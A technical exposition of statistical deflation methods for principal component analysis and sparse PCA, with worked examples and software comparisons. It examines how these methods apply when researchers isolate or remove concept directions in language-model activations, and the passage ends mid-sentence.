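# Statistical deflation and the isolation of concepts in neural activations

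## What deflation is and why it works for principal components

Deflation is a way to find several directions in a data set one at a time. An analyst finds the direction that does best on some criterion, subtracts its contribution from the data, and searches again in what is left. Its classic use is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many variables with a few combinations of them that keep as much of the variation as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace PCA back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, and the simplest form of deflation is named after Hotelling.

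Researchers now run a similar loop on the numbers that a neural network computes internally. They look for a direction that represents truth, style or deception, and sometimes they delete it and look for another. In PCA, subtracting one component provably leaves the others intact, but the proof requires a property that most concept directions lack.

### Activations, directions and scores

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. If the list has p numbers, the activation is a point in p-dimensional space, where p is usually in the thousands for a large language model. Stacking the activations from n inputs as rows gives a data matrix X with n rows and p columns. We assume throughout that the analyst has subtracted the average activation from every row, so each column has mean zero.

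A direction is a vector w of length 1 in the same space as the activations. An input's score is the dot product of its activation with w, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The score measures how far the activation extends along w. The product Xw lists the scores of all the inputs, with w as the weight vector. Projection replaces an activation x with x − (x·w)w. This removes the part of x that lies along w, so the score along w becomes zero, and leaves the part at right angles to w unchanged.

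The covariance matrix C has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off it. C is enough to compute the variance of the scores along any direction w, which is wᵀCw, and the covariance of the scores along any two directions v and w, which is vᵀCw. Two directions can be orthogonal even if their scores are correlated, because orthogonality requires vᵀw = 0, which depends only on the angle between the directions, while uncorrelated scores require vᵀCw = 0, which depends on the data. For example, when people's heights are plotted against their weights, the axes are orthogonal but the heights and weights are correlated.

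Connecting directions with concepts requires labels. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a label, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and its weights define a direction. An alternative that takes less computation is the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. For a two-class label, this vector is proportional to the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the label.

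### Concepts as directions

The idea that a direction might represent a concept owes much to word embeddings, the vectors that older language models assigned to words. In some of them, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one gender vector could describe both. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the idea from there to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, which made the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They count two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak form, that some features are directions,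 though Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it. How well linear probes work can also depend on how the feature is defined. On a network that had learned the board game Othello, probes for black against white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish between using a direction for measurement and using it for intervention. One could use a gender direction to check whether gender plays a part when a model screens résumés, and shifting activations along a harm direction can make a model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse, or refuse harmless ones. Researchers extract such directions one at a time largely because they assemble and label examples that differ in one concept, then estimate one vector from them. Nobody has a complete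 list of a model's concepts from which to estimate all the vectors jointly. At Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built 171 emotion vectors from stories about characters feeling each emotion. They found that content unrelated to emotion could influence the readings, so they computed the top principal components of emotionally neutral text and projected these out of every vector.

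Analysts also remove directions step by step because, after they project out one probe's direction, a new probe can often still predict the label. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the fitting and projection until a new probe fails. Like deflation in PCA, this procedure alternates between finding a direction and removing it, but it uses a different criterion to find the direction.

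### Hotelling's deflation

In PCA the criterion is variance. The analyst wants the unit vector w for which wᵀCw is largest. As Jolliffe and Cadima show with a Lagrange multiplier, any solution must satisfy

Cw = λw

for some number λ. A vector with this property is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue: multiplying by C stretches or shrinks the vector without turning it. The eigenvalue is also the variance of the scores, because wᵀCw = λwᵀw = λ. So the first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A covariance matrix is symmetric, and a symmetric p × p matrix always has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

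One could compute all p of them together. Hotelling's deflation computes them in sequence:

1. Find the unit vector w that maximises wᵀCw.
2. Replace C with C − (wᵀCw)wwᵀ.
3. Go back to step 1 with the new matrix.

The term wwᵀ is a p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th coordinates of w. Multiplying it by the variance wᵀCw gives the covariance matrix of an imaginary data set that varies only along w, with that same variance. Step 2 subtracts this matrix from C.

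It is not obvious that the second pass will then find the second principal component of the original data. Subtracting a whole matrix changes every entry of C, and might well have tilted the remaining eigenvectors. That it does not is a proposition which Mackey, in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*, states and proves. Let v₁, …, vₚ be the eigenvectors of C, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₚ, and deflate with one of them, vⱼ, to get Ĉ = C − λⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ. Then Ĉ has the same eigenvectors as C and the same eigenvalues, except that λⱼ has become 0. The proof multiplies Ĉ by vⱼ and then by any other eigenvector vᵢ:

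Ĉvⱼ = Cvⱼ − λⱼvⱼ(vⱼᵀvⱼ) = λⱼvⱼ − λⱼvⱼ = 0

Ĉvᵢ = Cvᵢ − λⱼvⱼ(vⱼᵀvᵢ) = λᵢvᵢ − 0 = λᵢvᵢ

The upper line holds because vⱼ is an eigenvector of C, so Cvⱼ = λⱼvⱼ. The lower line holds because C is symmetric, which makes its eigenvectors orthogonal, so vⱼᵀvᵢ = 0. Once the leading eigenvalue is 0, the second-largest becomes the largest, and the next search finds its eigenvector. No eigenvalue has become negative, so Ĉ is still the covariance matrix of some possible data set and the loop can continue.

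The proposition applies to exact eigenvectors, but a computer finds approximate ones. *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis* (Liao, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses how small errors in early rounds carry into later ones.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a network's activations have two coordinates, (S+N, N), where S is the concept and N is something unrelated to it. S and N are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This example is the case a = 1 of the family (S+aN, N), which Jin and colleagues study.

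The variance of S+N is 2, the variance of N is 1, and the covariance between the coordinates is 1, because N is all that they share. So C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues solve

(2 − λ)(1 − λ) − 1 = λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0,

which gives λ₁ = (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618 and λ₂ = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382. To find the eigenvectors, put each eigenvalue back into Cv = λv. The top row reads 2a + b = λa for a vector (a, b), so b = (λ − 2)a, and scaling to length 1 gives v₁ ≈ (0.851, 0.526) and v₂ ≈ (0.526, −0.851). Multiplying the activation (S+N, N) by each of these gives the scores.

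| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.851, 0.526) | (0.526, −0.851) |
| Eigenvalue (variance of the scores) | 2.618 | 0.382 |
| Share of total variance | 87% | 13% |
| Score | 0.851S + 1.376N | 0.526S − 0.325N |
| Part of the score's variance due to S | 28% | 72% |

Now deflate once. The matrix 2.618·v₁v₁ᵀ has rows (1.894, 1.171) and (1.171, 0.724). Subtracting it from C leaves

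(0.106, −0.171) and (−0.171, 0.276).

This is 0.382·v₂v₂ᵀ, up to rounding. Multiplying it by v₁ gives (0, 0) and multiplying it by v₂ gives 0.382·v₂, consistent with the proposition. The entries are very different from the old ones, and the covariance between the coordinates has changed sign, but the second eigenvector and its eigenvalue are unchanged.

The last row of the table shows that the smaller component follows the concept S more closely than the top component does. PCA ranks directions by variance and uses no labels, and most of the variance in this data set comes from the unrelated quantity N, so the top component mostly reflects N. Deflation worked exactly as intended here, but it isn't designed to isolate a concept.

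### What holds together, and for which directions

In this example, as in any exact PCA, the directions are orthogonal (0.851 × 0.526 − 0.526 × 0.851 = 0) and their scores are uncorrelated. Because v₂ is an eigenvector of C, the covariance of the scores is v₁ᵀCv₂ = λ₂v₁ᵀv₂ = 0. For eigenvectors, then, having orthogonal directions is equivalent to having uncorrelated scores.

The components' variances, 2.618 and 0.382, also add up to 3, the same total as the coordinates' variances of 2 and 1. We can therefore calculate the share of the variance that each component explains and add the shares without counting anything twice. Jolliffe and Cadima do this for nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. The first component, roughly overall size, explains 78.8% of the variation and the second, an aspect of shape, explains 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot of these components shows over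 95% of the variation.

Removing one principal component leaves the others unchanged. *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I* (Camacho, Smilde and colleagues, 2019) notes that because scores and loadings are both orthogonal in PCA, an algorithm may compute the components simultaneously or one by one. A loading is the vector that records how strongly each coordinate of the data follows a score. In general it differs from the weight vector w that produced the score. Regressing the coordinates on the scores along w gives the coefficients Cw/(wᵀCw), where C is the covariance matrix. These equal w when w is a unit eigenvector of C, so in PCA one vector can serve as both weight and loading. For the same reason, deflating the covariance matrix by Hotelling's formula, projecting the first eigenvector v₁ out of every activation, and subtracting from each coordinate its prediction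 from the first score all leave the same covariance matrix.

Each of these facts can fail when the direction is not an eigenvector, and a direction derived from labels generally is not one. Suppose each input in the example is labeled "yes" when S is positive and "no" otherwise. The label is correlated with the first coordinate and independent of the second, so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0). A least-squares probe gives (1, −1), up to scale, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels N and leaves S. Multiplying by C turns (1, 0) into (2, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 0). Both directions change, so neither is an eigenvector. For a two-class label, the mean-difference direction is an eigenvector of C exactly when it is also an eigenvector of the within-class covariance, which describes the variation among inputs with the same label. Nothing about how a network learns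 makes this true in general.

In language models too, the top principal component does not always match the concept of interest. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared ways of choosing a vector to add to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model to change its answers. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, adding the mean-difference vector produced the target answer 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the top principal component of the activations. In the paper's plots of those activations, the PCA-based directions failed to separate the two kinds of answer. The two methods gave more similar directions in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which had three models play hundreds of characters and ran PCA on the average activation for each character.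 The first component lined up fairly well with the mean difference between the models' default assistant persona and the other characters. At the middle layer of every model, the cosine of the angle between them was above 0.71, which means the angle was less than about 45 degrees. The paper still recommends using the mean difference when repeating the work on another model, because the first component there may not be the assistant direction.

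## Subtracting a direction that is not an eigenvector

Statisticians encountered the problem of non-eigenvectors in sparse PCA. An ordinary principal component gives some weight to almost every variable, which makes it hard to interpret. Sparse PCA allows each direction only a few non-zero coordinates and looks for the one with the most variance within that limit. The best such direction is generally not an eigenvector of the covariance matrix C. Many authors still used Hotelling's deflation to find further directions, although its proof requires eigenvectors.

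In 2008 Mackey worked out what goes wrong when the subtracted direction is not an eigenvector, and compared Hotelling's rule with five alternatives. None of the subtractions depends on sparsity, so w can be any unit vector, including a mean-difference direction or the weights of a probe.

### Hotelling's rule on other directions

If the coordinates are rotated so that w is the first axis, the top-left entry of C is the variance of the scores along w, and the rest of the first row and column holds the covariances between those scores and the other coordinates. Hotelling's rule, Ĉ = C − (wᵀCw)wwᵀ, sets the top-left entry to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. If w is an eigenvector, the covariances are already zero, so the whole first row and column become zero. For any other direction, some of the covariances are nonzero and remain in Ĉ, even though the variance along w is now zero.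 No data set can have such a covariance matrix, because scores with no variance are constant and so have zero covariance with everything.

Mackey gives an example with the matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1), which is also the covariance matrix of the activations (S+N, N). The direction is w = (1, 0). The variance along w is 2, and subtracting it leaves the rows

(0, 1) and (1, 1).

The eigenvalues of this matrix solve λ² − λ − 1 = 0, so they are 1.618 and −0.618. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances and cannot be negative, so the result is not a covariance matrix.

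This causes trouble in the next round, because most sparse PCA algorithms assume a matrix without negative eigenvalues. The next search may also find a direction that partly overlaps the one just subtracted, since Ĉw = Cw − (wᵀCw)w is zero only when w is an eigenvector. In the example, the leading eigenvector of Ĉ is (0.526, 0.851), which is 58 degrees from (1, 0) instead of 90. Its eigenvalue, 1.618, is larger than the total variance that should remain, 3 − 2 = 1.

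### Deleting a direction or regressing out a score

Projection deflation replaces C with

Ĉ = (I − wwᵀ)C(I − wwᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. This is the covariance matrix of the data after projecting w out of every activation. In the rotated coordinates it sets the whole first row and column to zero, so the covariances go along with the variance. Negative eigenvalues cannot occur, because Ĉ is the covariance matrix of an actual data set. Some research on language models uses the word "deflation" in this sense. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) treats it as another name for orthogonal projection, and uses it to keep selected information about content away from a small add-on that models writing style.

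Schur complement deflation replaces C with

Ĉ = C − CwwᵀC/(wᵀCw).

This also clears the first row and column, and it reduces the remaining entries by the part that the scores along w account for. For normally distributed data, Ĉ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates given the score, and Mackey derives the formula this way. Whatever the distribution, if we regress every column of X on the scores Xw and keep the residuals, their covariance matrix is Ĉ. This operation on the data is called score deflation. *Best Subset Solution Path for Linear Dimension Reduction Models using Continuous Optimization* (2024) uses it for sparse PCA, multiplying each input's score by the loading and subtracting the product.

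Applied to the same example, the three rules give very different results:

| Deflation with w = (1, 0) | Remaining matrix | Eigenvalues | Remaining activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1.618, −0.618 | none exists |
| Projection | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 0 | (0, N) |
| Schur complement | (0, 0), (0, 0.5) | 0.5, 0 | (0, (N−S)/2) |

Projection and score deflation both subtract a vector multiplied by the input's score, which is S+N here. Projection uses the vector w = (1, 0). Score deflation uses the loading Cw/(wᵀCw) = (1, 0.5), whose second entry is the slope from regressing N on S+N. Score deflation therefore subtracts (S+N)/2 from the second coordinate, N, and leaves (N−S)/2.

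Projection acts on the rows of X, moving each activation onto the plane orthogonal to w independently of the other inputs. Score deflation acts on the columns, making each one orthogonal to the score vector Xw. Each column contains one coordinate's values over all n inputs, so it is a vector in n-dimensional space, as is Xw. Score deflation therefore needs a data set to estimate the loading, and its result changes if the data change.

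Projection deflation and score deflation are both least-squares fits. *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis* (2008) describes projection deflation as subtracting the best approximation of the data that varies only along w. With w fixed, the best coefficients are the scores Xw. Score deflation instead fixes the scores and fits the vector, and the best vector is the loading. Because w is one of the possible vectors, score deflation never leaves more total variance than projection deflation. In the example, score deflation leaves 0.5 and projection deflation leaves 1.

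The choice also affects how the next direction relates to the last one. After projection, an unrestricted search finds a direction orthogonal to w, but its scores may still correlate with the old ones. Here the next direction is (0, 1), whose score N has a correlation of 0.71 with S+N. After score deflation, all remaining scores are uncorrelated with the old one, so in this example they are multiples of S−N. In two dimensions, the next direction can be orthogonal to w and also have scores uncorrelated with the old ones only if w is an eigenvector.

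Sparse PCA forces a similar choice, because sparse directions generally can't be orthogonal and also have uncorrelated scores. In *msPCA*, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2026) present a package that can enforce either constraint, and they apply it to the daily returns of 423 stocks after projecting out the market-wide component. With orthogonal directions of ten stocks each, three of the four components were separate groups of utilities and the fourth contained real estate companies. With uncorrelated scores, one component covered the utilities and the others contrasted different sectors, such as homebuilders against financial and industrial companies. The uncorrelated version also explained substantially less variance. Both sets of components are correct under their own constraint, so an analyst who reports "the second factor" also needs to report which constraint was used.

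In *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables*, Liu, Niang and colleagues (2020) look for a sparse vector u over the rows of the table, such as documents, and a sparse vector v over the columns, such as words. They then replace X with (I − uuᵀ)X(I − vvᵀ), which removes the component along u from every column and the component along v from every row.

Whether projection or score deflation is better for isolating a concept depends on the direction. Projecting out (1, 0), the mean-difference direction for the sign of S, leaves (0, N), which contains no S. Score deflation with the same direction leaves (0, (N−S)/2), where half the variance comes from S. The second coordinate contained no S beforehand, but the score was a mixture of S and N, so subtracting a multiple of it from N introduced some S. With the least-squares direction (1, −1), the score contains only S, so score deflation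 removes S completely, while projection leaves some behind. Score deflation with this direction coincides with LEACE, a one-step method of erasing a concept.

### How a removed direction comes back

When an analyst removes several directions that are not at right angles, a later projection can undo an earlier one. Mackey shows this with the identity matrix, the covariance matrix of two uncorrelated coordinates a and b, each with variance 1.

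1. Project out w₁ = (0.707, 0.707). The activation (a, b) becomes ((a−b)/2, (b−a)/2). The coordinates now cancel along w₁, so the score there is zero.
2. Project out w₂ = (1, 0). The activation becomes (0, (b−a)/2). The first coordinate is no longer there to cancel the second, and the score along w₁ is 0.354(b−a), with variance 0.25.

The direction w₁ has regained a quarter of its original variance. The information that used to lie along it has not come back, because the original score was proportional to a+b, which is uncorrelated with b−a. But the activations still vary along w₁, so a later search could select it again.

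This can only happen if w₂ is not orthogonal to w₁. A mean-difference direction computed after w₁ has been projected out avoids the problem, because the remaining activations are all orthogonal to w₁ and so is any difference between their averages. The problem can occur when researchers estimate two concept directions separately on the original activations and then project them out one after the other.

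In sparse PCA, the overlap can arise even when the search uses the deflated matrix. Suppose the direction chosen after step 1 may have only one non-zero coordinate. The candidates are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both overlap w₁. Without this sparsity limit, projection keeps the search away from old directions. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), which looks for spatial patterns shared by several cell types, proves for its own criterion that searching the projected data reaches the same optimum as requiring new directions to be orthogonal to the old ones. Cheng (2026), in *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA*, notes that repeated projection gives no such guarantee for sparse components.

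The remedy for re-entry is to subtract only the new part of each direction. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation keeps a running list of orthogonal unit vectors. When a new direction wₜ arrives, it computes

qₜ = (I − P)wₜ / ‖(I − P)wₜ‖,

where P is the projection onto the space that the earlier directions span and the double bars denote length. So it takes away whatever the earlier directions already cover and rescales the rest to length 1. Orthogonalised projection deflation then projects out qₜ instead of wₜ:

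Ĉ = (I − qₜqₜᵀ)C(I − qₜqₜᵀ),

where C is now the matrix left by the previous round. Orthogonalised Hotelling's deflation puts qₜ into Hotelling's formula and subtracts (qₜᵀCqₜ)qₜqₜᵀ. In the example, taking the part along w₁ away from w₂ leaves (0.5, −0.5), so q₂ = (0.707, −0.707). Projecting out q₂ leaves the zero matrix, as it should after removing two different directions from a two-dimensional space.

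*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) applies this to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a small number of features. One concept may be split over several features whose vectors overlap, so the paper orthogonalises the vectors of the most active features by Gram–Schmidt and removes the activation's projection onto the space they span.

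Schur complement deflation needs no such correction. If Cv = 0 for some earlier direction v, both terms of the Schur complement formula give zero when multiplied by v, so v stays removed. Mackey also proves that orthogonalising wₜ first makes no difference, because the part of wₜ that overlaps earlier directions contributes nothing to the formula. In the identity-matrix example, Schur complement deflation with w₁ and then w₂ also leaves the zero matrix.

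Mackey summarises the properties for directions that need not be eigenvectors:

| Deflation | Variance along w becomes zero | All covariances with w become zero | Result is a covariance matrix | w stays removed in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's | yes | no | no | no |
| Projection | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Schur complement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Orthogonalised Hotelling's | yes, for q | no | no | no |
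| Orthogonalised projection | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" means that the property can fail. Orthogonalised Hotelling's deflation is identical to the ordinary version in the first round, so it can also produce negative eigenvalues. From the second round on, it sets the variance along q to zero, but some variance may remain along w.

Orthogonalising the subtraction doesn't make the reported directions orthogonal. The analyst subtracts q but still reports w, because w is sparse enough to interpret and q may have many non-zero coordinates. Finding sparse directions that are themselves orthogonal is much harder. Del Pia and Zhou (2026), in *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports*, prove that finding the best pair is NP-hard even when the covariance matrix has only two non-zero eigenvalues, so no fast algorithm is known and probably none exists. They also give an algorithm that can get arbitrarily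 close to the optimum in a reasonable time if the numbers of components and non-zero eigenvalues are fixed. Cheng's method extracts orthogonal sparse directions one by one. For every permitted set of coordinates, it restricts the earlier directions to that set, orthogonalises them by Gram–Schmidt and finds the best direction orthogonal to them. It then keeps the best result over all the sets.

### Variance and additional variance

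When directions overlap, adding their variances counts some variation more than once. In the running example, w₁ = (1, 0) has variance 2 and the first principal component, (0.851, 0.526), has variance 2.618. The sum is 4.618, but the total variance of the data is only 3. *From explained variance of correlated components to PCA without orthogonality constraints* (Chavent and Chavent, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the total variance is 14 and the first principal component accounts for 9. Two directions very close to that component appear to explain about 18 together.

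Mackey instead counts the additional variance of each direction. This is the variance of the original data along the part of w that earlier directions do not cover:

additional variance = qᵀC₀q / qᵀq, with q = (I − P)w,

where C₀ is the covariance matrix before any deflation. In the example, removing the part of (0.851, 0.526) along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.526), which points along the second coordinate. The variance there is 1. The two directions therefore explain 2 + 1 = 3, which is all the variance there is.

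This definition measures how much variance lies in the space the directions span, not how much new information the second score contains. Because the formula divides by qᵀq, even a direction very slightly different from (1, 0) would add the full variance of 1. A stricter alternative, adjusted variance, regresses the new score on the old ones and counts only the residual. By that measure, the second direction in our example adds 0.138. Chavent and Chavent object to measures based only on the spanned space because such measures make no deduction for correlated scores when the directions are orthogonal. But adjusted variance depends on the order of the components, as *Optimal Projected Variance Group-Sparse Block PCA* (2017) notes. In our example, starting with the principal component instead would raise the total from 2.14 to 2.72.

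The overcounting occurs in current software. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet benchmarked eight packages on the pit props data, a standard test set of 13 measurements on 180 pieces of timber, and extracted six sparse components with each. For the sparse PCA in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the variances of the components added up to 89.5% of the total. Ordinary PCA reached 87.7%, the most that any six orthogonal directions can explain. The scikit-learn sum was higher only because its components overlapped. A package that uses Mackey's deflation reached 80.0%, but its directions overlapped too. The absolute dot products between pairs added up to 0.626, and would be 0 for orthogonal directions.

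Generalised deflation, Mackey's last method, changes the search as well as the subtraction. An ordinary search on the deflated matrix looks for the unit vector w with the largest wᵀĈw. This puts overlapping directions at a disadvantage, because the part of w that lies in the removed space uses up some of its length and contributes no variance. Generalised deflation maximises the additional variance directly:

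maximise wᵀĈw / wᵀ(I − P)w,

subject to the limit on non-zero coordinates. It then projects out q, exactly as orthogonalised projection does, and so has the same properties in the table. For example, suppose that the new part of w makes up half of its squared length and that the data have a variance of 4 along that part. The ordinary search would give w a value of 2, and the generalised search would give it 4. If there were no limit on non-zero coordinates, the two searches would find equally good directions, because the ordinary one could choose q itself.

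Even this procedure is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice in each round without looking ahead. *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components* (2022) notes that deflation finds the best set of components in ordinary PCA but is not guaranteed to do so in sparse PCA.

### Tests on timber and gene data

Mackey compared the six methods on the pit props data, extracting six directions with at most four non-zero coordinates each. Mackey searched for the directions with two algorithms, DCPCA, which *A D.C. Programming Approach to the Sparse Generalized Eigenvalue Problem* (2009) also tests on these data, and GSLDA, a discrete search over which coordinates to include. Mackey also used GSLDA to extract eight directions, with between two and nine non-zero coordinates, from the activity of 21 genes in 5,759 cell nuclei from fruit fly embryos. The table shows the share of variance explained by all the directions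 together, counting only additional variance.

| Deflation | Pit props, DCPCA | Pit props, GSLDA | Gene expression, GSLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's | 73.4% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Projection | 77.8% | 81.2% | 76.8% |
| Schur complement | 79.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Orthogonalised Hotelling's | 63.2% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| Orthogonalised projection | 77.2% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| Generalised | 78.9% | 82.2% | 79.6% |

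Both versions of Hotelling's deflation did worse than every other method in all three tests, with the difference appearing after the first few directions. With DCPCA on the pit props data, Hotelling's and projection deflation explained the same amount of variance in the first two rounds. In the third, Hotelling's explained an additional 0.935, projection 1.464 and Schur complement deflation 1.926. Hotelling's fourth direction added 1.301, more than its third, so the components were no longer in order of importance. Liu and colleagues warn that sparse components can come out in the wrong order and that many publications neglect this because they look only at the first component.

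The results don't show which of the sound methods is best. On the same data, Schur complement deflation came first with DCPCA but fell behind both projection methods with GSLDA, so the search algorithm mattered as well as the subtraction. Orthogonalising the projections prevents re-entry, but it made little difference to the total and slightly lowered it in two of the three tests. Generalised deflation came first in both GSLDA tests, by almost three percentage points on the gene data. This is partly expected because the table ranks the methods by the quantity that generalised deflation maximises in each round.

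Percentages from other papers may not be comparable with these. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Ma, 2011) used Schur complement deflation on the pit props data and reported that six directions explained 74.3%. That figure is adjusted variance, and the six directions had 15 non-zero coordinates in total, while Mackey allowed up to 24.

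## How overlapping components contaminate later ones

Mackey ranked deflation methods by the variance they explained, which doesn't show whether they found the right directions. Checking that requires data with known components. A series of three papers in chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurements, constructs such data for sparse PCA. José Camacho, Age Smilde, Edoardo Saccenti and Johan Westerhuis published part I in 2020, and Rasmus Bro joined them for parts II and III.

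In part I of *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful*, Camacho and colleagues showed that popular sparse PCA algorithms fail to reproduce sparse data accurately, even when the data has no noise. In part II, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2021) traced much of the failure to deflation. When components share variables, subtracting one component can move another's variance into variables where it does not belong. Deflation can also create variance in directions where the data had none.

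### A correct direction with the wrong score

Part II demonstrates the transfer of variance on three variables built from two independent quantities, xa and xb, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

(xa, xa + xb, xb)

In the paper's illustration, the data come from a medical experiment, where xa is variation of no interest and xb is the level of disease. One component puts xa into the first two variables, so its loading, scaled to length 1, is p₁ = (0.707, 0.707, 0). The other puts xb into the last two, with loading p₂ = (0, 0.707, 0.707). The loadings share the second variable and are 60 degrees apart. A researcher looking for markers of the disease should pick the second and third variables and ignore the first.

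Suppose that the analyst finds p₁ exactly and projects it out.

1. The score is 0.707·xa + 0.707·(xa + xb) = 1.414xa + 0.707xb.
2. Multiplying the score by p₁ gives the part to subtract, (xa + xb/2, xa + xb/2, 0).
3. Subtracting it leaves (−xb/2, xb/2, xb).

Projection removes all of xa, as intended. But the first variable, which originally contained no xb, now consists only of xb, and its correlation with the disease has changed from 0 to −1. The paper prints this entry as +xb/2, but the sign must be negative, because projection leaves a score of zero along p₁, so the first two entries must cancel.

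The analyst used the correct loading but the wrong score. Projection uses p₁ as both the loading and the weight vector, so the score picks up some xb through the shared variable. The weights (1, 0, 0) would have given xa alone, and subtracting xa times (1, 1, 0) would have left (0, xb, xb), which is the second component intact. Regressing each row on p₁ and p₂ together would also give the right scores, but the analyst has not found p₂ yet. More generally, Camacho and colleagues argue in Part I that the usual PCA formulas for scores, residuals and explained variance no longer apply because sparse components may not be orthogonal.

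The same thing happens with any two overlapping loadings. If the data are t₁p₁ᵀ + t₂p₂ᵀ, where t₁ and t₂ are the true scores and p₁ has length 1, then projecting out p₁ leaves

t₂(p₂ − (p₁ᵀp₂)p₁)ᵀ.

The second score remains, but its loading loses the part along p₁ unless the two loadings are orthogonal. When they are not, any variable that belonged to the first component but not the second now contains some of the second, usually with the opposite sign. In the running example, (S+N, N), projecting out the loading of S, (1, 0), instead removes N from the first coordinate, which did contain it.

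The distortion carries over into the next search. In the three-variable example, the remaining data vary only along (−0.408, 0.408, 0.816), which is 30 degrees from p₂. A sparse search limited to two variables could go further wrong, because the best direction using the second and third variables has the same variance, 1.25, as the best direction using the first and third, so the deflated data don't favour the correct pair.

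Let the three variables be neurons in a language model, where xa is how formal a text is and xb is whether its statement is true. The first neuron responds to formality, the third to truth, and the second to both. A researcher projects out the formality direction, estimated without error, and then looks for truth. The first neuron now predicts truth perfectly, although in the model it has nothing to do with truth. Projection adds no information, because the deflated activations are a linear function of the original ones, so every linear probe on them has an equivalent on the originals. But a researcher who reads the deflated data neuron by neuron will misidentify which neurons represent truth. This mistake is easy to make with sparse probes, which *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes as a common way to find out whether and where a network represents a concept.

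Some concepts in real models overlap about as much as the two loadings in this example. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) represents each concept by a set of axes and compares the leading 20 axes for sentiment, expressions of depression and political leaning in five language models. Removing the sentiment axes from the depression axes would leave the depression axes with 67–78% of their squared length, as would the reverse for the sentiment axes, compared with 75% in the three-variable example. Political leaning overlapped less with the other two concepts, and removing its axes would leave theirs with 82–97% of their squared length.

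Camacho and colleagues consider their example highly unlikely in practice, and no real data set is so clean. However, the transfer does not require noise-free data. If random noise were added to every variable, projecting out p₁ would still put −xb/2 into the first variable.

Chemists had already met this problem in multiblock partial least squares, which predicts an outcome Y from several blocks of measurements X. Westerhuis and Smilde (2001), in *Deflation in multiblock PLS*, compared ways of deflating. Subtracting each block's own scores from X made the predictions worse. Subtracting scores computed from all the blocks together gave the same predictions as treating the data as one large block, but it mixed up the information from the separate blocks. Deflating Y instead of X avoided both problems.

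### Variance that the data never had

A data set with n inputs spans at most n dimensions. If each input has more than n coordinates, there are directions in which the data do not vary. Analysts often use sparse PCA on such data. *Beyond Regularization* (2025) calls the method suitable for data with many variables and few samples. It works with a gene-expression matrix of 34 samples and 12,600 variables, so the samples span at most 34 dimensions.

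An ordinary principal component with non-zero variance always lies in the span of the rows of X, so it is a weighted sum of those rows. A sparse direction may fall outside the span, because a weighted sum of dense rows rarely has zeros where the sparsity limit requires them. Camacho and colleagues regard this as an expected effect of any constraint, and harmless in itself if the constraint is realistic. Problems arise when the analyst deflates with such a direction.

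If two variables are always equal, each data point has the form (a, a), and the data vary only along (0.707, 0.707). Let a have variance 1. A search for a direction with one non-zero coordinate may return (1, 0), and projecting this out leaves (0, a). The total variance has fallen from 2 to 1, but half of what remains lies along (0.707, −0.707), where the original data had none. The next search will find a second component, (0, 1), even though the original data had only one dimension.

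In general, if the removed direction w makes an angle θ with the span of the data, projection creates variance of

sin²θ · wᵀCw

outside the span, where wᵀCw is the variance of the scores along w. In the example θ is 45 degrees and the created variance is 0.5.

Part II offers two diagnostics for this fault. AngD is the angle between a component's direction and the span of the original data. VarA is the share of a component's variance that comes from directions present in the deflated data but absent from the original data. For a direction w of length 1, it simplifies to

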